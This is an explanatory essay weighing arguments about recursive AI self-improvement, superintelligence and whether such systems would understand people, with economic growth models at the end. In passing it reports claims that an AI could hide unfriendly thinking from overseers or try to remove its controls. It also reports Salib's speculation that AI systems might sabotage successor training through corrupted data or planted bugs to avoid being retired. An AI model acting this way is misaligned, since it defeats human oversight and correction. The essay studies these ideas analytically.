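# Self-improving AI: whether it is possible, how far it could surpass people, and whether it would understand them

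## The three premises and what they mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which are in turn better at the same work. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe begin from it. In full, these arguments need three premises:

1. AI systems can improve themselves repeatedly.
2. The systems that result would vastly exceed human ability.
3. Those systems would understand people, both their language and their values.

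The three premises are separate claims, although writers often treat them as a single prediction. Evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Most of the present debate concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a programming environment, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a small trial. As an ordinary user, he gave an AI system one short request to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried several changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the system that built it, as expected given how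 little computing power an ordinary user gets. AI building AI is therefore already commonplace, but the first premise requires that the new system be better than the one that built it, and that this happen again.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument for the first two premises comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who made it. It could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in which machine ability would rise rapidly and leave human intelligence far behind.

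The argument depends heavily on Good's definition, which begins with a machine that already exceeds everyone at everything, and it does not show how people would come to build one. Good did respond to the objection that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be pointless because human brains are cheaper to produce in the usual way. He guessed that such a machine could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. The word "unquestionably" is also a weak point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote the sentence and answer that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a scarce input such as computing power limits the process.

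Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later retellings sometimes drop this condition, and Good gave no reason to expect the machine to be docile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) starts instead from a "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself until it reaches superintelligence, a level far above the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the web forum LessWrong, describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and rewrite its own source code, without human help, until it reached or passed the human level. This fills the gap in Good's account, but it requires the bolder claim that a program much less able than its programmers can do what they could not. Yudkowsky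 advised designers to prepare for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, partly as a safety margin and partly because he thought a very rapid rise most likely.

Current systems change parts of themselves rather than rewriting themselves from top to bottom. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a survey of self-improving language models, describes some systems that revise their own instructions, some that build up a memory or a library of skills, some that alter the network's numerical weights, and others that rewrite the code around the network. The "self" is different in each case, and an improvement to the surrounding code may leave the underlying model unchanged.

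### How one premise can hold while another fails

Suppose each system designs a better successor, but each gain is half the size of the one before. A system that starts at 100 on some scale of ability rises to 110, then 115, then 117.5, and never reaches 120. The first premise is true because the improvement never ends, but if the best people stand at 110, the second is false. J. S. Hall similarly argues that even if people can one day build an artificial intellect equal to their own, and that intellect can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

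The second premise could also be true without the first. Engineers might build a vastly superhuman system by adding chips and data for decades while making every design decision themselves. So even if recursive self-improvement is impossible, superintelligence might still be possible, though it would take longer or cost more.

Whether the third premise can fail while the second holds depends on the definition of superintelligence. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in almost every field, including social skills, as TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala report. On that definition, at least part of the third premise follows from the second. But self-improvement might not produce a system that fits the definition. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which are useful for optimising AI systems, from the broad ones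 that matter in the wider economy, and they allow that the narrow ones might advance rapidly without the broad ones. The resulting system could outdo every living engineer and still be very bad at telling when someone is joking. It would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it could still be dangerous.

The third premise can also hold by itself. An experienced nurse understands what patients say, how they will behave and what they would want, but she cannot redesign a brain. The same might be true of a language model.

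### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from the most advanced AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham trace much confusion to the phrase itself. Everyone who uses it means that the abilities of AI systems feed back into improving AI systems. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself rises. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic mean a fully autonomous process.

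Whitfill and Cunningham, who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with other economists, stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. The longer paper replaces it with four narrower terms. In the table, "R&D" means the research and engineering that produces better technology, here better AI systems.

| Term | What has to be true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
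| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | The effect may be tiny; most technologies arguably qualify |
| R&D automatability | AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Companies may still employ people, and progress may still slow |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress in AI speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs | People may still do part of the work, and the acceleration may later fade |
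| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | How far a real system would get before something stopped it |

The rows are not successive stages. AI could take over all of AI research and progress could still slow down, if each discovery made the next one so much harder to find that the new system's extra ability could not make up for it. Progress could also accelerate while a fixed number of people kept working alongside the machines. Full autonomy and acceleration are therefore separate properties, and a company handing most of its programming to AI is not yet evidence of either. The last row is also much stricter than Good's usage, since he spoke only of leaving human intelligence far behind and never of infinity.

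Self-improving systems can also be classified by what improves. Zhang and colleagues adopt a 2015 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy that has three categories. In self-modification, a program merely changes its own code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. In weak recursive self-improvement, it gets better at its task within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In strong recursive self-improvement, it gets better at improving. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current language models and agents in the weak category and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong one. Someone who follows Karpathy could say of the same systems that recursive self-improvement has begun. The two views differ partly in where they draw the boundary of the system. Zhang and colleagues look at what a system can do to itself, whereas the economists' loop can include an entire company,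 with its staff and data centres.

Conitzer saw the practical effect of this at a meeting on AI safety in October 2026. His working group had to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its members soon found that they had to define the term. One question was whether it would still apply if people did some of the steps. Conitzer observes that this already seems to describe the present. Another was whether it would apply if AI did all the work while people supplied the hardware and approved each proposal. In that case, people might go on approving proposals they no longer understood.

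### What "vastly exceed" could mean

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. The account below draws on *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary that an online reading group used.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice at any speed, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot. In the summary's example of how the forms differ, a person who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel will find it only a little sooner than one.

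A calculation that would take a person longer than the age of the universe is not within that person's ability "in practice", which is the sense that matters to the argument about risk. Quality therefore does not reduce to speed, even though a person with enough paper and patience could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand.

Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so all of them could indirectly achieve the same things, even where their direct strengths differ. He was confident that machines could go far beyond brains, and gave physical reasons. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and a machine can have more of them than would fit inside a skull. People could also copy a digital mind at will, edit it, and perhaps let copies share memories. However, faster components do not necessarily make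 thought faster by the same factor. Good already expected computers to switch about a million times faster than the brain, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do a vast number of things at once, as the brain does.

Conitzer sorts the possibilities by their consequences for people. Self-improvement might fizzle out. If it took off, it might produce a supercharged version of present AI that stays largely within computers, a system that builds and runs factories but reasons in terms people can follow, or a system whose concepts people cannot grasp. He compares people in this last case to a dog whose owner is choosing between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or the park first, but the owner has no way to ask it about the move. The comparison also bears on the third premise, since a system might know a great deal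 about people and still be unable to consult them about its most important decisions.

### What it means to understand people

"Understanding humans" covers at least three abilities. Suppose a passenger writes to an airline's AI agent, "Wonderful, another delay." An agent that understands her language recognises the praise as a complaint. An agent that can predict her behaviour expects her to cancel unless it finds her another flight. An agent that knows her values can say that she would think it right for the airline to tell her about a competitor's earlier flight. The agent could have all three abilities and still not tell her about that flight, because whether it does depends on its motivation.

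It is also possible to have one of these abilities without the other. A shop's software may predict purchases from past sales without modelling what anyone thinks is right, and someone may know that a friend values his health but wrongly predict that he will go to the gym. Good's paper contains an early version of the claim about language. He expected that an ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language "with great facility", so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. The machine could do this without sharing the instructor's aims.

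Yudkowsky made the separation from motivation explicit. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, and he divided the task of building it into three problems. "Content" is getting a particular decision right, "acquisition" is building a system that can learn what friendliness requires, and "structure" is building one that wants to learn it. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but developers would have to solve the general problem of learning anyway to build any AI powerful enough to worry about. Only structure is specific to Friendly AI, and general progress in AI does not guarantee a solution to it.

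This is why both sides of the argument use the third premise. It offers reassurance against the old fear that a machine will take its orders too literally. Yudkowsky discusses an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computing machinery to do it, killing everyone. He points out that the story is alarming because everybody who hears it knows the request did not mean that. If an AI fully understood the complex judgements people use to know this, its designers might not need to compromise on what they ask of it.

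A few pages later, the same document says a careful designer should assume that an AI would probably succeed in hiding unfriendly thinking if it tried. To do that, the AI would need some idea of what its overseers look for and what would satisfy them. Understanding people better would help it both serve and outmanoeuvre them, so understanding alone doesn't show which it would do. Each side adds a premise about what the AI is motivated to do, and it is disputed whether understanding tends to bring obedience.

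### Which evidence bears on which premise

Philosophical arguments can show that a premise is coherent, or that one premise does not follow from another, but they cannot measure how large the gains from self-improvement would be. Mathematical models can show how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate. Their predictions about the real world are only as good as the estimates economists put into them. Experiments with systems that modify themselves test the first premise directly, usually on a small scale. AI companies' records cover research at full scale, though the companies choose what to count and publish. Comparisons with human performance can test the second premise only while people can still set and mark the tasks. Tests of language, prediction and moral judgement are relevant to the third, but a system can pass them all without caring about the answers. Evidence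 about motivation has to come from what systems do, in controlled experiments and in incidents where they acted against the wishes of the people in charge. Surveys of experts cover all three premises, but they measure opinions that experts form from the other kinds of evidence.

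## Philosophical arguments that machines could improve themselves far past human level

Good's argument starts from a machine that is more intelligent than any person. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added the steps that lead up to such a machine. He also presented the argument as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails.

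Chalmers uses "AI" in a special sense, for a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

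Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a more cautious forecast than that of Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers defines intelligence by outward behaviour alone. A system that produced superintelligent results would change the world whether or not it was conscious, so doubts about machine consciousness do not undermine the argument.

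### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

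The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the evolution of intelligence might take extraordinary luck, and that intelligent beings would find themselves only where that luck had occurred. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). A critic of the argument from the brain has to hold that the brain does something no artificial system could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he does not consider the matter settled.

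The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data, looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Today's language models are made this way. A critic of this step would have to claim that the limit on what people can build lies exactly at the human level, which would be a strange coincidence.

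### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ (AI above human level) to AI++ (AI far above it) comes from Good. Chalmers showed that it depends on an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people build a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, that system can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10 per cent a generation, intelligence would increase about a hundredfold in 49 generations. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that the gains might instead shrink with each generation, so that intelligence approached a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires every gain to reach a fixed minimum size, which makes the argument valid but leaves open whether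 real systems would meet that requirement.

The thesis need not hold for every possible system, or for ever. It is enough if it holds within one family of systems for as many generations as superintelligence takes. It also need not concern "intelligence", a word that some critics think names no single thing. Chalmers gives a version that replaces it with any ability G, for example skill at programming. Write G′ for the highest level of G that a given system could build into another. The argument then needs two conditions:

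- People can build something with more G than they have themselves.
- Among the systems that follow, whenever one has some multiple of another's G, it has at least the same multiple of the other's G′.

If the best system people can build has δ times their own G, then after n generations G grows by a factor of at least δ to the power n. This matters only if increases in G also increase some other ability H that people care about, such as skill in science. Chalmers thinks this is likely for a good number of abilities, but calls its extent an open question.

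Whether the thesis is true depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a scale where each system scores 10 per cent more than its maker, the thesis is true. On a scale that uses the logarithm of those scores, it is false, because each system adds the same fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of its maker's score. Chalmers answers that only scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence should count. This is of limited help, since people have no practice in telling a mind ten times as intelligent as Einstein from one a hundred times as intelligent.

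Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He mentions that Alan Turing's capacity for design was only slightly different from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate later. He also objects that the example shifts from intelligence to skill in design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers had said that he had no knockdown argument, and in his reply to the 26 commentaries on his paper he regretted that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

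At a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher, and teachers can train other teachers, so a superteacher could train still better ones and set off a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains sets a limit. Machines differ from pupils because their designer can change the "brain" as well as the lesson, but the parody still shows that the form of Good's argument proves nothing without evidence about how much each improvement contributes to the next.

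### Bostrom's ratio and Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Bostrom tried to describe those returns with a ratio, which Thorstad sets out in detail. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

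Once a machine does its own design work, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine further, stays constant, its intelligence grows at a steady percentage rate, which might be quite slow. Bostrom gets an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and grows without limit as the time approaches 18 months.

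Recalcitrance therefore has to fall, and Bostrom's historical evidence for this is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If roughly constant effort produced those doublings, each new unit of capacity must have taken less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which points to rising recalcitrance on Bostrom's own formula.

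Bostrom also lists ways in which a new machine might improve quickly. Engineers could simplify the first simulated brain so that it ran faster, let a system absorb the Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad grants all of these but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. However, no single person has read all of it, and a machine that had would be new. Bostrom's other suggestions are that one clever insight might be all that is missing, or that progress might speed up once a machine's general reasoning is good enough to work on its own design. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope that machines will improve quickly.

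Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a system gains by using its thinking to become better at thinking. He calls this gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

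The reaction grew so slowly because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without these late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Delay may matter as much for AI. A system that can improve itself by rewriting software or renting more servers benefits at once, whereas one that needs better chips has to wait for a factory to make them. Yudkowsky insists that he is not arguing by analogy, since a capable AI might try to remove the controls on it, which uranium bricks don't do.

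He then describes three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. If a million units of work return about 14 units, reinvesting those 14 raises the next return by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, so the process stops almost immediately. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already contains many intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it grows steadily without exploding, so AI would raise the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

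The third position, his own, is an "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 and quick returns. His main evidence is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Improving brains therefore did not become drastically harder along the way. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents. Yudkowsky calls his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". It also has the weakness that Thorstad found in the Turing example, because it covers progress up to human level rather than beyond it. Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

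### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad allows that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improvement would then make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He gives five reasons.

Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. A defender can reply that some versions of the claim are less extraordinary than others. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would grow a thousandfold in twenty years if it doubled every two years, and he regards this as too slow for the explosion that most authors have in mind. But it is fast enough for Chalmers, who asks only that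 AI++ follow AI+ within decades. Even this slower version needs strong evidence, because intelligence would have to double ten times in a row.

Thorstad also expects **good ideas to become harder to find**, much as a pond becomes harder to fish once people have caught the easy fish. One of his examples is the fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research, from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining ideas are hard to find no matter who looks for them. Chalmers's answer is that a more intelligent system may find new methods and "leap" to regions of possible designs that small steps would never reach. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. A stronger answer is that each improvement also adds to the supply of researchers. Progress then accelerates if the supply grows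 faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, which is an empirical question.

His next reason is **bottlenecks**. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Someone still has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power. Defenders accept the arithmetic but expect an intelligent system to look for ways around the slow part, as firms do when a supply runs short, and it might be able to replace a process that it cannot speed up. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that an AI would go from human level to superintelligence in days, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would get there at all.

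Physical constraints limit how far machines could improve. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the width of an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Chalmers agrees that physics imposes limits, but sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them. He and Thorstad disagree about how soon these obstacles would slow progress. Thorstad expects growth to slow while people or machines look for a way past each one, whereas Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

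Finally, Thorstad argues that **intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it**. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

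This is probably his most interesting reason, and it runs into the difficulty about scales. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of beating the same opponent. Yudkowsky adds that chess programs have recently improved much faster than the hardware they run on, and a self-improving system could produce better programs. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. They would also have to show that growth on that measure makes a system better at designing AI.

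His objections are strongest against Bostrom's figure of 18 months and the view that an explosion is the default outcome. They are weaker against the claim that machines could far surpass people after decades of uneven progress.

### How far above people a machine could go

How far machines could improve matters even if they improve slowly. Part of the case that they could improve a great deal rests on the advantages that Bostrom listed, such as faster components and easy copying. Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve fibres carry them at no more than about 120 metres a second, over a million times slower than light in a glass fibre, so the parts of a warehouse-sized brain would take much longer to coordinate than those of a data centre the same size. Copying matters because a human engineer takes twenty years or more to train, and her skill is lost when she dies. People can hold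 only a handful of items in mind at once, but a computer's working memory can be expanded by buying more hardware.

Another argument is that evolution had to produce a brain that could pass through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and grow from living cells, while an engineer can ignore all three constraints. Modern humans also evolved very recently, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence just at that point.

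Chalmers adds that speed and numbers might be nearly enough by themselves. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. It would have to work nearly 160 million times as fast as the whole team. He says such a being might stand to people as people stand to dogs, even if none of its individual thoughts were beyond a human genius. The example is flawed because much of the project's five years went on building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking does not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

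Several objections aim to show that there is less room than this, and they differ in how much they would prove.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain works well only with a human body and upbringing, and most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. In his view, a single brain cannot design a better one, though civilisation as a whole might, and civilisation already improves itself without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had answered similar points about bodies and culture by saying that builders could give an AI both. An AI can also learn from the same books, and thousands of copies can make up a research community. Chollet's argument allows for superhuman ability and sets no limit on it, but makes it much less plausible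 that a lone program would become superintelligent overnight. It suggests that improvement would go at the pace of a whole society of machines and people.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argues that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but nobody calls it superhuman. If Kelly is right, machines and people can't be ranked on a single scale, but a machine could still beat people at programming, persuasion and military planning, each measured separately. An argument about risk requires only that. Chalmers's version with G and H was meant for critics of this kind. Kelly's point still implies that these abilities may not rise together, as Cunningham and colleagues also allow.

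In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead any mind can predict. If the errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast of the same quality by only ten days. Kaj Sotala examined such limits in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) and concluded that they are real, but that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking. People have not necessarily reached these limits, and a planner that cannot foresee events can still react to them faster than its rivals.

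Mathematics sets similar limits. For some problems, every known method takes a number of steps that doubles whenever the problem grows by one item, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. Mathematicians have also proved that there are problems for which no computer can solve every case. These limits apply to people too. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected to Chalmers that an ordinary computer can never build a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that, if human minds are computable, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, so intelligence can vary widely within it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that inventing powerful technology does not require solving the problems that would defeat even a galaxy-spanning civilisation; a good approximation is often enough.

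The need for physical experiments only slows a machine down. Kelly mocks the belief that thought alone can produce discoveries, calling it "thinkism". Finding out how cells age, for example, requires watching them age. A superintelligent researcher might choose better experiments and run many at once, but each would still take time. Even Yudkowsky's story of a very rapid takeoff includes such a wait, because his imagined AI has to order proteins from a laboratory that takes seventy-two hours to deliver them. A system that had to run clinical trials or build chip factories would have to wait years rather than days.

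Of these objections, then, only Kelly's denies superhuman intelligence outright, and it does so by questioning the word.

### Whether a machine would want to improve itself

Chalmers thought that motives were more likely than any technical limit to prevent an intelligence explosion. One possibility he mentioned was that an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that creating a successor was against its own interests. The law professor Peter Salib developed this idea into a full argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

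Salib borrows three premises from people who fear AI: a highly capable system could have almost any goal, almost any goal would give it a reason to stay in existence and gather resources, and alignment (giving a system the goals its maker intends) is hard. People conclude from these premises that a system more capable than they are might destroy them. Salib argues that an AI about to build its successor should conclude the same about the successor.

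Salib imagines an AI whose aim is to make paper clips, and which gives a more capable successor an exact copy of its goal. If that goal is "I should make paper clips," the successor will want to make them itself, and the two will compete for the same steel. The first AI might try to avoid this by having the same reward signal govern both. But systems often learn to value something that merely accompanied reward in training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, always with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half of them were useless. In the same way, the first AI may have come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value that. The first AI would then consider the successor a disaster, even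 though it makes paper clips better.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks seeing the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument but only a few can improve on the best AI. Aligning a successor is hardest, and nobody has yet managed it. If AI systems gain the abilities in that order, they will understand the risk before they can take it. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

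One reply is that some improvements pose no threat to a system's goals, and Salib considers two of these. An AI could make exact copies of itself, which would share its goals. But he warns that copies become competitors if each wants only its own success, and that large groups can act in ways none of their members intended. An AI could also obtain faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is fairly low-risk, but he calls it limited and thinks people might notice an AI building a chip factory.

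This concession weakens Salib's argument more than he admits. Chalmers thought that copying and speed might be nearly enough for superintelligence, and an AI can get a good deal of both by renting servers, without needing a factory. Better tools and better code around a language model can also improve an AI without changing the model itself or whatever it values. Salib suggests that even a large gain in speed might change what a system cares about. He may be right, but that gives an AI much less reason to fear improving itself than the prospect of a successor with its own goals.

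Salib's argument also covers only systems that have lasting goals and act on them. A company can direct AI systems to help build the next model regardless of what those systems would prefer, and Salib admits that people might push AI past human level themselves. He speculates that existing systems would then have a motive to corrupt data, plant bugs or otherwise sabotage the work, partly because their owners tend to stop running obsolete models.

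Yudkowsky already expects most AI systems to have both of the motives that Salib sets against each other, a desire for more capability and a desire to avoid changes that would alter their goals. A system with both would immediately make the improvements that didn't threaten its goals, and work on alignment before attempting the rest. On Salib's own account, it would stop being reluctant to improve itself once it could give a successor its own goals. If it could do that before people had learned to give it their goals, it would have no further reason to wait.

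## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away depends on how much each gain in ability adds to the next. Economists and AI researchers often model this with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is some measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

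### Growth below, at and above r = 1

Suppose A takes 12 months to double for the first time. Each later doubling adds twice as much to A as the one before, at 2^r times the rate, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long.

If r is 1, the factor is 1 and every doubling takes 12 months, so A grows exponentially. If r is 0.8, the factor is about 1.15, and the first three doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months. A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is 1.2, the factor is about 0.87, and the first three doublings take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. Because each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same factor, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. A becomes infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

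| Time for A to grow | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| A thousandfold | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| A millionfold | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| To infinity | Never | Never | 7.7 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Researchers who use these models generally assume that something will stop the process first, so that the curve flattens. The equation could still describe part of the growth well. With r at 1.2, A would pass a million times its starting value half a year before the singularity, and a limit that applied only above that level would come too late to matter much to people living through it.

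The three columns differ hugely in the end but only slightly early on, when the second doubling takes between 10 and 14 months. Measurements of AI ability are rough, and Ord warns that they may not show which side of the borderline a real process is on.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models take the exponent from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. His equation for technological progress is:

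dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment, so twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its research staff to double its rate of progress.

The other exponent, β, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, gives two examples from AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Researchers made easy gains by removing duplicated text from training data and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data, but nobody can make either discovery again. In a 2020 study, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found the same pattern in fields from agriculture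 to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. Thorstad's figure for the rising effort behind Moore's law is one example.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress slows. Jones thought technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had grown too.

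Automated research changes the calculation because better software also increases the supply of researchers. Let A stand for efficiency, meaning the amount of research work that AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The supply of research labour is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

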